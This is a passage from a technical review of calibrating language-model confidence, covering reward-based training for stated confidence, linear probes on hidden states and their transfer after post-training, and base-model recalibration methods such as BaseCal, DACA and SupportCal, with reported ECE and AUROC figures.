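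Other penalties can reward the model for stating the wrong confidence. If the penalty were the plain difference between c and z, the best confidence for this answer would be 1.0. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* uses a plain difference, but it replaces z with the average of z and the model's success rate over eight attempts at the question. This only partly solves the problem. For a model that succeeds on 60% of attempts, the target is 0.8 when the answer is right and 0.3 when it is wrong. If the model cannot tell which attempts are right, its best choice is to state 0.8 every time, rather than 0.6.

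### A large improvement on factual questions

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter instruct model from the Llama 3 family with a reward algebraically the same as RLCR's. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. Average stated confidence fell from 0.87 to 0.40, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The paper calls the starting model "base", but it had already been through ordinary post-training.

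The reported starting ECE cannot be correct under the usual definition, because average confidence was 0.52 above accuracy and ECE cannot be smaller than that gap. The real improvement was therefore probably larger than the reported one. The Brier score is independent evidence of the improvement.

The overall figure also hides errors in opposite directions. After training, the model's ECE was 0.033 on Natural Questions but 0.211 on TriviaQA, down only slightly from 0.242 before training. It got 68% of the TriviaQA questions right, but the reported averages imply that its stated confidence averaged about 48%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it got 28% right and its stated confidence averaged about 44%. Training lowered the model's stated confidence but did not fully adjust it to the difficulty of each dataset.

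Guo and colleagues compared the model's predictions before and after training and found that they changed a lot at the digit that gives the confidence but little in the reasoning. This fits the circuit that Zhao and colleagues describe. A model may have some information about whether it is right but convert it badly into a number, and training can correct the conversion.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker during its reasoning when it was unsure. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without it and earned 0 with it. Under these rewards, using the marker gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is below about 57%. By calculation from their averages, training raised the share of wrong answers that were marked from 46% to 82%, but it also raised the share of right answers that were marked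 from 3% to 36%. The model therefore mainly became more ready to use the marker, and only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Pitfalls of training

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidences that a model states. Wang and colleagues found that three reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses before this training. Suppose a model states 0.3 once in 1,000 responses and training samples eight responses per question. On more than 99% of the questions, no sample would state 0.3, so training could not reinforce it even where it would earn a higher reward than 0.9. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics set than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

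The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model, before reinforcement learning, on examples whose confidences are spread evenly over the scale. With RLCR, this lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions. RLCR used only mathematics problems, and the training transferred poorly. Without the extra fine-tuning, ECE was more than twice as high on general questions as on mathematics, though still better than the 0.469 before any of this training.

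Even after training, stated confidence tends to cluster on a few values. Fan and colleagues counted how many different thresholds an operator could use with each model, and found only 10 and 12 for the two models trained to state their confidence on code. One of these models gave its highest confidence value to half of its answers, so an operator could not release only the most confident quarter.

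Fan and colleagues avoid this by reserving two tokens for "high" and "low" confidence and training their relative probability directly to match correctness. This is close to a trained version of P(True). When trained on code and tested on mathematics, the method had an ECE of 0.117, compared with 0.170 for RLCR. But it needs access to token probabilities, so it loses the main practical advantage of asking the model for its confidence.

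Training for calibration may also reduce accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that the two goals conflict when an overconfident model learns both from a single reward. On AIME 2024, accuracy was 32.8% with RLCR and 40.0% with a reward for correctness only, a difference of about two of the 30 problems. Averaging over larger sets of mathematics problems, Fan and colleagues found RLCR 2.4 percentage points less accurate than correctness-only training, while Wang and colleagues found it 1.2 points more accurate, so any loss of accuracy is probably small. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* also tried rewarding the reasoning only for correctness and the confidence only for calibration. This gave an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR.

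### Whether training changes the verdict

If a model has not been trained to report its confidence, an operator should not treat its stated 90% as a 90% chance of being right. The number can still be useful for ranking answers, particularly with a strong model, provided that the operator keeps the prompt fixed and chooses the threshold on labelled questions. After suitable training, the operator can use the number as an estimate of risk, but only for kinds of question on which they have checked it.

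Guo and colleagues compared an untrained and a trained model in a tool that looks up evidence when the model's stated confidence is low. With the untrained model, the tool looked up evidence for 13% of the questions and got 21.8% of all questions right, fewer than the 25.9% it got right without any lookups. With the trained model, it looked up evidence for 48% and got 41.6% right. Looking up evidence for every question gave 28.4%. Some of the gain may come from the trained model answering better, rather than from better decisions about when to search.

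RLCR helps less when a tool only needs to rank answers by confidence. When Fan and colleagues kept the half of the mathematics answers with the highest stated confidence, 71% were right for the untrained model, 93% after training for correctness only, and 95% after RLCR. Most of the improvement from 71% to 95% came from the model getting better at mathematics.

A low average ECE is not enough to show that a developer's training has worked. An operator should test easy and hard questions separately and check that average confidence falls by about as much as accuracy from the easy set to the hard one.

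## Reading confidence from internal states

Token probabilities and stated confidence are both outputs of a model, and post-training can distort either of them. A probe instead reads the activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. If tuning changes how a model expresses uncertainty but leaves the uncertainty in its activations, a probe could still recover it. Probes rank right answers above wrong ones on questions like those in their training data. But they often add little to a careful reading of the outputs, and they transfer poorly to other kinds of question.

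### How to build a probe

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A linear probe converts one hidden state, h, into a probability that the answer is right:

p(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here w has one weight for each number in h, and w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results. The probability is 0.5 when w · h + b is 0, and 0.88 when it is 2. Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, to minimize cross-entropy loss on answers labelled right or wrong.

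Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, followed a careful version of this recipe with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 instruct model:

1. Give the model 444 programming tasks and save the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model writes any code.
2. Run the code it then writes against the task's tests, and label the task as passed or failed.
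3. Set aside a fifth of the tasks. Use only the others to choose the layer and fit the weights.
4. Score the tasks set aside, and repeat everything with 50 random splits.

The average AUROC was 0.881. The held-out test is essential because each hidden state has 2,560 numbers and there were only about 355 training tasks. With so many more weights than training tasks, a linear classifier can fit almost any labels perfectly, even random ones. Choosing the layer by its score on the held-out tasks would also have inflated the result.

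The best layer to probe is usually somewhere between the middle and the end of the network, but *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) found that it varied with the model and the dataset. The choice of token determines what the probe can distinguish. A probe on the last prompt token predicts whether the model will get the question right, so it gives the same score to every answer the model might sample. This is enough for an abstention rule, and it can save the computation needed to generate an answer. A tool that picks the best of several answers needs a probe on the answer tokens.

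Unlike a raw token probability, a probe requires access to the model's activations, so outsiders cannot probe a closed model. It also requires a set of labelled answers for training, usually hundreds or thousands. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation when the model is already generating the answer.

### Supplied answers and generated answers

Some of the highest scores come from Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*. Linear probes on three instruct models had AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000 on four datasets, while detectors based on sampling never exceeded 0.541.

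This gap is much larger than an operator should expect. The test used a right and a wrong answer to each question from the datasets, rather than answers generated by the models. The probes read the hidden states for each answer, but the sampling detectors used only the question, so they could not tell the two answers apart and were bound to score close to 0.5. Aiersilan points out this mismatch.

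Supplied answers may also favour the probes. On HaluEval, where the linear probes scored at least 0.997, a language model generated the wrong answers. If those answers differ in style from the right ones, a probe could score well by recognizing the style. A classifier given only the text would help check this, but the study did not include one.

Probes score lower when models write their own answers. Mrykhin and Malykh tested Qwen3 models with an ordinary linear probe and with a version that also trains a few extra vectors to insert into the model's input. The table gives the AUROC of the linear probe, followed by that of the extended version:

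| Model | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.766, 0.793 | 0.821, 0.879 | 0.514, 0.519 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.762, 0.856 | 0.776, 0.839 | 0.700, 0.734 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.755, 0.868 | 0.704, 0.783 | 0.737, 0.838 |

These scores are useful and roughly match those of the best internal-state detectors in *OpenHalDet*. But the GSM8K results are less impressive than they look, because in Liu's experiment with Qwen3-14B, response length alone had an AUROC of 0.849 on that dataset, higher than that of any linear probe here.

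Di Cicco checked whether prompt length could explain the probe's performance. Length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657, and the probe still scored 0.842 after a correction removed the linear effect of length from every number in the hidden state. However, the tasks also came in easy, medium and hard tiers, and Di Cicco did not test how well those labels alone predict success.

A rough label of a question's difficulty can account for much of a probe's success at predicting whether a model will answer correctly. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes on hidden states with baselines that used features of the prompt, including a coarse category of question. The models' accuracy ranged from 62% in one category to 20% in another. The probes predicted correct answers at most 3 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline,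 which was within the noise, and 2.5 points less accurately on the obscure questions.

A probe that mostly measures difficulty can still be useful. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that routing questions by the spread of a distribution of answers, read from the model's internal representations, cut the number of generated tokens by 30% to 47% with no loss of accuracy. An operator should first check whether a simpler method would measure difficulty equally well.

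### What a probe adds to the outputs

Most studies compare a probe with one simple output score, such as the average log probability. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) used a harder test. They trained a classifier on almost all the information available without access to the activations, including the prompt, the answer text, the token probabilities and the agreement between samples, then measured how much its AUROC rose when they added a probe's score.

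The model performed two cybersecurity tasks. In one, it had to recall the identifier of an attack technique or software weakness from a description, and an answer counted as an error if it included a nonexistent identifier. The other was a multiple-choice test.

| Task and model | Outputs and prompt | Probe alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Recall, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
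| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

On the recall task, a probe reached a high AUROC of 0.944, but adding it to the classifier raised the classifier's AUROC by only 0.002. The identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. The same identifiers could occur in the training and test data, so the classifier could learn which ones were invented. This is a dataset artefact, and it would not help the classifier with an invented identifier it had never seen.

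The probe added more on the multiple-choice test. For Llama, part of the gain arose because the baseline included only the text of the chosen option. When Li and colleagues added the model's full response to the baseline, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039.

I think the difference between the two tasks is smaller than these figures suggest. An AUROC of 0.989 means the classifier puts 1.1% of the pairs of right and wrong answers in the wrong order, so its score can't improve by much. With the full response included for Llama, the probe corrected between 14% and 17% of the misordered pairs in all four cases, a modest but fairly consistent contribution. The classifier also needs labelled answers and several samples per question, so an operator who can generate only one sample per question might still prefer the probe.

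A weak baseline can make a probe look much better than it is. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers over fifty questions to get a direction, then scored new answers by how far their hidden states lay along it. On ARC-Challenge, choosing the option with the highest score raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B from 48% to 80%. But the 48% came from the probability of each option's text, with the options presented one at a time. Multiple-choice questions are harder this way because the model's input never includes the alternatives.

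Armstrong and colleagues suggest that hidden states contain more information about correctness than the model's outputs use. To establish this, their comparison needs a stronger baseline, such as the probabilities of lettered options shown together. The largest gains, 38 to 52 percentage points, were on TruthfulQA, where a direction in the hidden states may only pick out answers that sound like popular misconceptions. That would help on this dataset without showing that the hidden states represent which answers are true.

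Other evidence suggests that a probe picks up little knowledge that is private to the model it reads. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. On standard tests, probes on the model's own hidden states did no better than probes on other models' hidden states for the same question. The researchers suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right.

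Probes may be unable to detect some errors. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, rather than whether its answer is true. For one class of hallucination, the hidden states largely overlap with those of factual answers, and standard detectors fail. This could explain why probes also did worse on self-consistent errors in the tests by Tan, Sun and colleagues. Recalling a misconception learned in pretraining may produce internal states much like those produced by recalling a fact.

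### Transfer between kinds of question

Mrykhin and Malykh trained a linear probe for Gemma 3 12B on two of their three datasets and tested it on the third. Its AUROC was close to guessing each time, at 0.549 on TriviaQA, 0.512 on MedQA and 0.568 on GSM8K. The extended version reached 0.625 on TriviaQA but was close to guessing on MedQA (0.527) and GSM8K (0.516).

One possible reason is that the directions differ between kinds of question. Armstrong and colleagues fitted separate directions to school science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA. In most cases these were close to perpendicular, with cosines below 0.17 in absolute value, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 would mean perpendicular. The science direction worked fairly well on biology and history questions, but on HellaSwag's passage endings it was 11 to 27 percentage points less accurate than the model's own probabilities.

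A change of answer format can cause the same problem. The science direction came from short, supplied answers. When the researchers used it to choose among five model-written answers to each TriviaQA question, accuracy fell slightly, from 36.0% to 35.3%. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 46.7%.

A probe trained on the wrong questions can get both the scale and the ranking of its scores wrong, which is a serious limitation for a general assistant. A temperature fitted on the wrong questions also distorts the scale but mostly leaves the ranking intact.

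### Confidence directions in base and tuned models

Miao and Ungar (2026) present the best evidence for hidden knowledge in base models in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, published in March. They had models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times, and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probe explained up to 55% of the variation in that share on test questions.

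A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate itself without solving the problem. It explained up to 85% of the variation, but its weights were almost perpendicular to those of the first probe, with a cosine below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy and fails to use it when stating a confidence. The low cosine does show that the two probes rely on largely different information, but it is weaker evidence of a complete separation than it seems, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

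The researchers also found a direction that separates high from low stated confidence, and steered the model by adding or subtracting that direction while it generated its rating. A direction taken from the base model also worked in the tuned version, so tuning had left it usable. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's average stated confidence fell from 88% to 39% with moderate steering and to 11% with stronger steering. But this direction controls what the model says about its confidence, and Miao and Ungar did not transfer the accuracy probe from base to tuned models in the same way.

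Their correction for overconfidence combines the two. The probe estimates the model's accuracy on a question, and steering then moves the stated confidence towards that estimate. They compared the ECE of four sources of confidence on competition mathematics, including SteerConf, which combines answers to prompts that ask for more or less caution:

| Model | Token probability of the answer | Stated confidence | SteerConf | Stated confidence with steering |
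| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.684 | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.735 | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.750 | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 |

Steering gave by far the lowest errors, but the comparison leaves out the probe's own estimate. Since steering is only meant to reproduce that estimate, an operator might do as well or better by using it directly, without generating 50 steered ratings per question. The model names in the comparison are also those of the base versions, so the results are not evidence that steering repairs a tuned model.

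### Whether a probe survives post-training

An operator who trains a new probe after every update only needs the information to remain in the model's internal states. Tuning seems to make it easier to read. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), probes made fewer errors on the tuned versions of Olmo 3 than on the base models, and with a million labels the full gain was already present after SFT. At each of seven sizes of Qwen2.5, probes for whether a statement is true made 13% to 40% fewer errors on the instruct model than on the base model.

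*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found the same pattern in Olmo 2 7B for facts the model had to track within a prompt. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 with SFT and stayed level through DPO and RLVR. In a separate reinforcement learning run on code, the model's own recall of such facts fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps, while probe accuracy showed no detectable trend. A probe would be most useful in this case, because the output got worse while the information stayed readable. However, none of these probes predicted whether the model's own answers were right.

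Reusing an old probe is a stricter test, because the information also has to stay in the same direction. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found directions that separate true from false statements in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. These directions were very similar in the base, SFT and instruct versions, while the direction for refusing harmful requests changed. The statements were simple, such as which country a city is in.

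The most direct test comes from Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, published in October. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to recognize harmful requests and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's instruct model. The other was a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its stronger R1 model. On XSTest, whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, the AUROC barely changed:

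| Base model | AUROC on the base model | Change, distilled | Change, instruct | Rotation, distilled | Rotation, instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | −0.006 | 35° | 34° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | +0.017 | 35° | 24° |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | +0.027 | 31° | 17° |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | +0.006 | 31° | 17° |

On a second set of prompts, the largest loss was 0.015. The rotation is the angle between the directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts in the base model and in its successor. Under a simple model in which both groups of prompts form round clouds, the old probe still keeps cos 35°, or 82%, of the separation after a 35° rotation. For the distilled Llama model, a newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.930. Keeping 82% of the separation would reduce that to 0.886, and the old probe scored 0.897.

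The threshold transferred less well to the distilled models than the ranking did. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

The study covers distillation by SFT and ordinary instruction tuning, which for Llama included RLHF. It does not cover training by reinforcement learning alone. Tsatsos looked at some models trained that way, but their activations had hardly changed from those of the base models, so the results could not show whether a probe still works after the activations change substantially. A longer run of reinforcement learning might change them more.

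Correctness probes may also transfer less well from a base model to its tuned version than probes for harmful requests. Whether a request is harmful does not depend on the model, but tuning can change which questions a model gets right. If a base model fails at long division and its tuned version has learned it, an old probe that reads the activations perfectly would still predict a wrong answer to every long division problem. The missing experiment is to train a correctness probe on a base model's own answers, apply it unchanged to the tuned model's answers, and compare it with a new probe. BaseCal works in the opposite direction, using a linear map from the tuned model's hidden states to those of the base model.

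### Probes that read a separate model

Another way to avoid the problem is to put the probe on a different model. In *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026), a second model, the observer, reads the source documents, the question and the finished response. A probe averages the observer's hidden states over the response's tokens and estimates the chance that the sources do not support the response. The observer never changes, so tuning the chat model can affect the probe's estimates only by changing the chat model's responses. The method also works on responses from closed models.

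The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 labelled responses from RAGTruth, a dataset of responses based on retrieved documents. With four observers, its AUROC on test responses was between 0.879 and 0.894. Leaving one of the six response-writing models out of training lowered its AUROC by about 0.02, which suggests that a moderate change in the chat model's style would do little harm.

Asking each observer whether any part of the response was unsupported, and reading the probability of "Yes", gave an AUROC of only 0.418 to 0.728. The probe did better, but it had learned from thousands of labelled examples and the question had none, so the gap is not strong evidence that hidden states contain more information than outputs do. A fairer comparison is with LettuceDetect, a text classifier trained on the same dataset, whose larger version scored 0.864. The probe scored 0.015 to 0.030 higher,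 and averaging the two tools' scores raised the AUROC to 0.924, so they make partly different mistakes.

A grounding probe checks a response against documents, so it can't judge an answer that a model gives from memory. Mrykhin and Malykh tested this harder case on TriviaQA by using one model's hidden states to check another model's answers. Each probe generally did best on answers from its own model. But for any set of answers, the best probe was usually the one on the largest model, Qwen3 32B, whichever model had written them. This fits Ashuach and colleagues' finding that a model's own hidden states offer no advantage on standard tests.

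An observer is also sensitive to its settings. During development, Rathmayr and colleagues sometimes ran theirs at a different numerical precision from the one used in training, and its AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

### From a ranking to a probability

A logistic probe outputs a number between 0 and 1, which can be a well-calibrated probability on familiar questions. Training adjusts the offset b until the average prediction equals the share of right answers in the training data, as long as it does not reweight the examples. In the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, a probe had an ECE of 0.050 or less. But this calibration depends on how often the model is right, so even a probe with a good AUROC can become poorly calibrated if that rate changes.

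The grounding probe's scores can be miscalibrated when the share of responses with unsupported claims changes. Its ECE was 0.073 to 0.088 over all the test responses, 35% of which contained unsupported claims, but as high as 0.121 on individual types of task. Its training gave equal total weight to supported and unsupported responses, as if half of all responses were unsupported. At that rate, a score of 0.9 means the odds that a response is unsupported are 9 to 1. For a chat model that makes unsupported claims in only 10% of its responses, those odds have to be multiplied by 0.1/0.9, which gives 1 to 1, or a 50% chance.

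Tuning can also make a probe's scores too low. Suppose a correctness probe was trained on a model that was right half the time, and an update raises the model's accuracy to 80%. An answer with a score of 0.5 is now right about 80% of the time, assuming the update doesn't change the distribution of scores among right answers or among wrong answers. Under that assumption, the operator can correct the scores by multiplying the odds by 4, but needs newly labelled answers to measure the new accuracy.

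## Taking the probabilities from the base model

A probe needs labelled answers. An operator who has the tuned model's base model doesn't need labels, because they can use the base model's probabilities as a reference while the tuned model still writes the answers. Three recent methods do this, and all rely on the base model being well calibrated. They remove most of the overconfidence on multiple-choice questions and easy trivia, but much less on harder open questions.

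### Rescoring the answer

The simpler version of BaseCal, which Tan and colleagues call ReEval, has three steps:

1. The tuned model answers the question.
2. The base model reads the same prompt followed by that answer, and gives a probability to each token of the answer.
3. The average of these probabilities is the confidence.

c = (1/T) Σ p_base(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Here x is the prompt and T is the number of tokens in the answer. The base model generates no text, so one pass through it is enough. But the operator has to keep a second model of the same size in memory and run it on every answer.

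The second version, Proj, avoids running the whole base model on each new answer. A language model's output layer turns its last hidden state into token probabilities. Tan and colleagues ran both models on the same questions and answers, saved the last hidden states, and fitted a linear map, Wh + b, that brings the tuned model's states as close as possible to the base model's. They used at most 10,000 questions per dataset and no labels. To score a new answer, the operator passes the tuned model's hidden states through the map and then through the base model's output layer. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, W has about 17 million weights, compared with billions in the model.

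The map has to reproduce the length of the hidden states as well as their direction. When the researchers trained it to match direction alone, its ECE on TriviaQA was between 0.50 and 0.61 and almost equal to its Brier score, which happens when the confidence is close to zero for every answer.

### BaseCal against the alternatives

Tan and colleagues tested instruct models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Olmo 2 families, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Averaging over the three models gives these ECEs:

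| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | SQuAD | MMLU | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability | 0.242 | 0.483 | 0.399 | 0.524 | 0.204 | 0.370 |
| P(True) | 0.221 | 0.376 | 0.450 | 0.534 | 0.271 | 0.370 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.265 | 0.477 | 0.287 | 0.420 | 0.336 | 0.357 |
| Stated confidence | 0.224 | 0.315 | 0.336 | 0.379 | 0.184 | 0.287 |
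| BaseCal, linear map | 0.070 | 0.286 | 0.195 | 0.320 | 0.058 | 0.186 |
| BaseCal, rescoring | 0.057 | 0.264 | 0.181 | 0.277 | 0.041 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling with labels | 0.047 | 0.084 | 0.078 | 0.082 | 0.143 | 0.087 |

Rescoring cut the error of the tuned model's own token probabilities by more than half, and the linear map did nearly as well. Stated confidence was the best of the other methods that need no labels. The comparison puts semantic entropy at a disadvantage because the researchers only rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. Its ECE is therefore a poor guide to how well it would rank answers in a hallucination detector.

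On the four free-form sets, temperature scaling with labels was far better than rescoring, with an average ECE of 0.073 against 0.195. It was worse only on MMLU, probably because the researchers fitted the temperature on MMLU's large training set, which consists of questions from other tests. Temperatures transfer poorly to new kinds of question. The linear map did not have this problem. Its ECE on a free-form set was about the same whether it was trained on that set or a different free-form set.

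Larger models had lower expected calibration error (ECE) after rescoring. On TriviaQA, rescoring reduced ECE from 0.341 to 0.112 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 0.209 to 0.044 for the 72-billion-parameter one. The linear map also achieved an ECE below 0.06 after each stage of Olmo 2's post-training.

On Natural Questions, an operator who read the rescored values as probabilities would have done better to give every answer the same probability. The map that gave almost no confidence to any answer had ECEs of 0.25 to 0.29 there, which implies that the models got only about 25% to 29% of the questions right. Using that percentage for every answer would give a Brier score between 0.19 and 0.21, while rescoring had Brier scores between 0.23 and 0.27. The rescored values may still have ranked the answers usefully.

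### Truth or familiar wording

Even in a perfectly calibrated base model, the average token probability of an answer can differ from the chance that the answer is right. Suppose the model gives the first token of a director's name a probability of 0.30 and the next two tokens 0.98 and 0.99, because the rest of the name follows from the beginning. The average is 0.76, but the model would produce that name only 29% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory covers the probability of the whole answer (added up over all its wordings), not the average over its tokens. Names like this may be one reason for the high ECEs on the harder question sets.

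Unfamiliar wording can have the opposite effect. If the base model gives a high probability to the bare word "Paris", but the tuned model writes "The capital is Paris", the base model might assign the four tokens probabilities of 0.02, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.95. The average is 0.59, although "Paris" itself gets 0.95. Tan and colleagues limited this problem by asking for brief answers and putting five examples in the prompt. They did not test long answers, where more of the tokens would reflect style.

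Rescoring also cannot catch errors that the base model makes too, such as repeating a popular misconception. It should help most with errors that post-training introduced or made the model more confident in. None of BaseCal's experiments rescores true and false answers that are equally common in the pretraining text, which would be one way to measure how much the score depends on familiarity.

### Fitting one temperature to the base model

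DACA (disagreement-aware confidence alignment) is a method for multiple-choice questions that changes only the tuned model's temperature. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, describe the procedure:

1. Run both models on unlabelled questions and record the probability of each option.
2. Keep only the questions on which both models choose the same option.
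3. Find the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's, as measured by KL divergence.

After that the operator no longer needs the base model.

An example shows why the method drops the disagreements. Suppose a base model assigns the four options probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 on each of ten questions, and is perfectly calibrated. Its first choice is right on six questions, its second on two, and each of the others on one. The tuned model always gives its choice 0.97 and the other options 0.01 each. Its choice matches the base model's first choice on seven questions and is right on five of them. On the other three, it picks the base model's second choice and is right on two, so its accuracy is 0.70.

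Because the tuned model's probabilities have the same shape every time, the best temperature is the one that makes its confidence equal to the average probability the base model gives to the same choices:

| Questions used for fitting | Base model's average probability for the tuned model's choice | Best temperature | Tuned model's confidence afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven agreements | 0.60 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
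| All ten | 0.48 | 4.5 | 0.48 |
| Three disagreements | 0.20 | Infinite | 0.25 |

With four options, the top option's probability is at least 0.25 at any temperature. The target on the disagreements alone is 0.20, so fitting to them raises the temperature without limit. When the fit also includes the agreements, the disagreements still lower the confidence to 0.48, far below the accuracy of 0.70.

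The base model is calibrated over the ten questions together, but it gives the second choice 0.2 on all of them, so its probabilities don't show on which three the tuned model has learned something new. Using only the agreements also leaves a gap, because it sets the tuned model's confidence to 0.60, the base model's accuracy. Luo and colleagues prove that matching a perfectly calibrated base model leaves some error whenever the two models differ in accuracy.

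In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the disagreements on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Fitting on all questions lowered the model's ECE on MMLU from 0.108 to 0.103, while DACA lowered it to 0.078.

### Giving disagreements a graded weight

Dropping every question on which the tuned and base models disagree can discard a lot of data. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *SupportCal* that the median tuned model disagreed with its base model on 28.9% of questions in MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, and 46.7% in MathQA, a set of mathematics word problems. SupportCal keeps these questions but gives most of them a small weight.

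For each disagreement, it divides the base model's probability for the tuned model's choice by the base model's highest probability. In the example this ratio is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. A ratio near 1 means that the base model nearly made the same choice. SupportCal then computes the same ratio for one or more other base models of similar size and averages these. The weight is the product of the two numbers:

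w = u × c

where u is the ratio from the tuned model's own base model and c is the average from the others. Agreements have a weight of 1. If c is 0.6 in the example, each disagreement has a weight of 0.2. The best temperature is then 3.3, and the tuned model's confidence is 0.57.

The paper also derives when a finite temperature exists. For each question, take the average of the tuned model's raw scores z, weighted by the base model's probabilities p, and subtract their plain average:

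m = Σ p_k z_k − (1/K) Σ z_k

Here K is the number of options. The best temperature is finite exactly when the weighted average of m over all questions is positive. In the example, m is about 1.6 for an agreement and −0.23 for a disagreement. A few disagreements therefore do limited harm, but a fit on disagreements alone has no finite solution.

In the example, SupportCal does slightly worse than DACA because DACA had already left the tuned model underconfident and the disagreements raised the temperature further. SupportCal helps when DACA leaves a model overconfident, which seems to be the usual case. When the researchers added the disagreements back at full weight, a portion at a time, ECE fell until about half were included and then rose again. A temperature that starts too low and rises past its best value would produce the same curve, so the experiment does not show that particular disagreements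 carry useful information.

The evidence for the second opinions has a similar weakness. With the ratio u alone as the weight, ECE was higher than DACA's in all five cases the paper presents. Multiplying u by c brought ECE down to about DACA's level or below, but c is never above 1, so it also shrinks every weight. A useful control would be to give every disagreement the same small weight, such as 0.3, and measure how much of the gain remains.

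### Results on medical and mathematics questions

Luo, Lin and colleagues compared their method with DACA and several methods that use only the tuned model. One of these, CAPE, averages the model's probabilities over different orders of the options. The table gives ECE for Google's Gemma 3 27B, then averages over all the tuned models tested on each set:

| Method | Gemma 3 27B, MedMCQA | 12 models, MedMCQA | 7 models, MathQA |
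| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability, untreated | 0.301 | 0.319 | 0.264 |
| Stated confidence | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.522 |
| Stated confidence, five samples | 0.277 | 0.297 | 0.413 |
| CAPE | 0.137 | 0.180 | 0.075 |
| DACA | 0.039 | 0.067 | 0.078 |
| SupportCal | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.057 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from using the base model, and the two methods that do so differ little. SupportCal had a lower ECE than DACA for all 12 models on MedMCQA, but by only 0.016 on average. CAPE had a lower ECE than SupportCal for three of the seven models on MathQA. CAPE needs several runs per question but no base model, so it is worth trying when the base model is unavailable. Both base-model methods left large errors on a set of tweets labelled by sentiment, with an average ECE of 0.166 for DACA and 0.151 for SupportCal.

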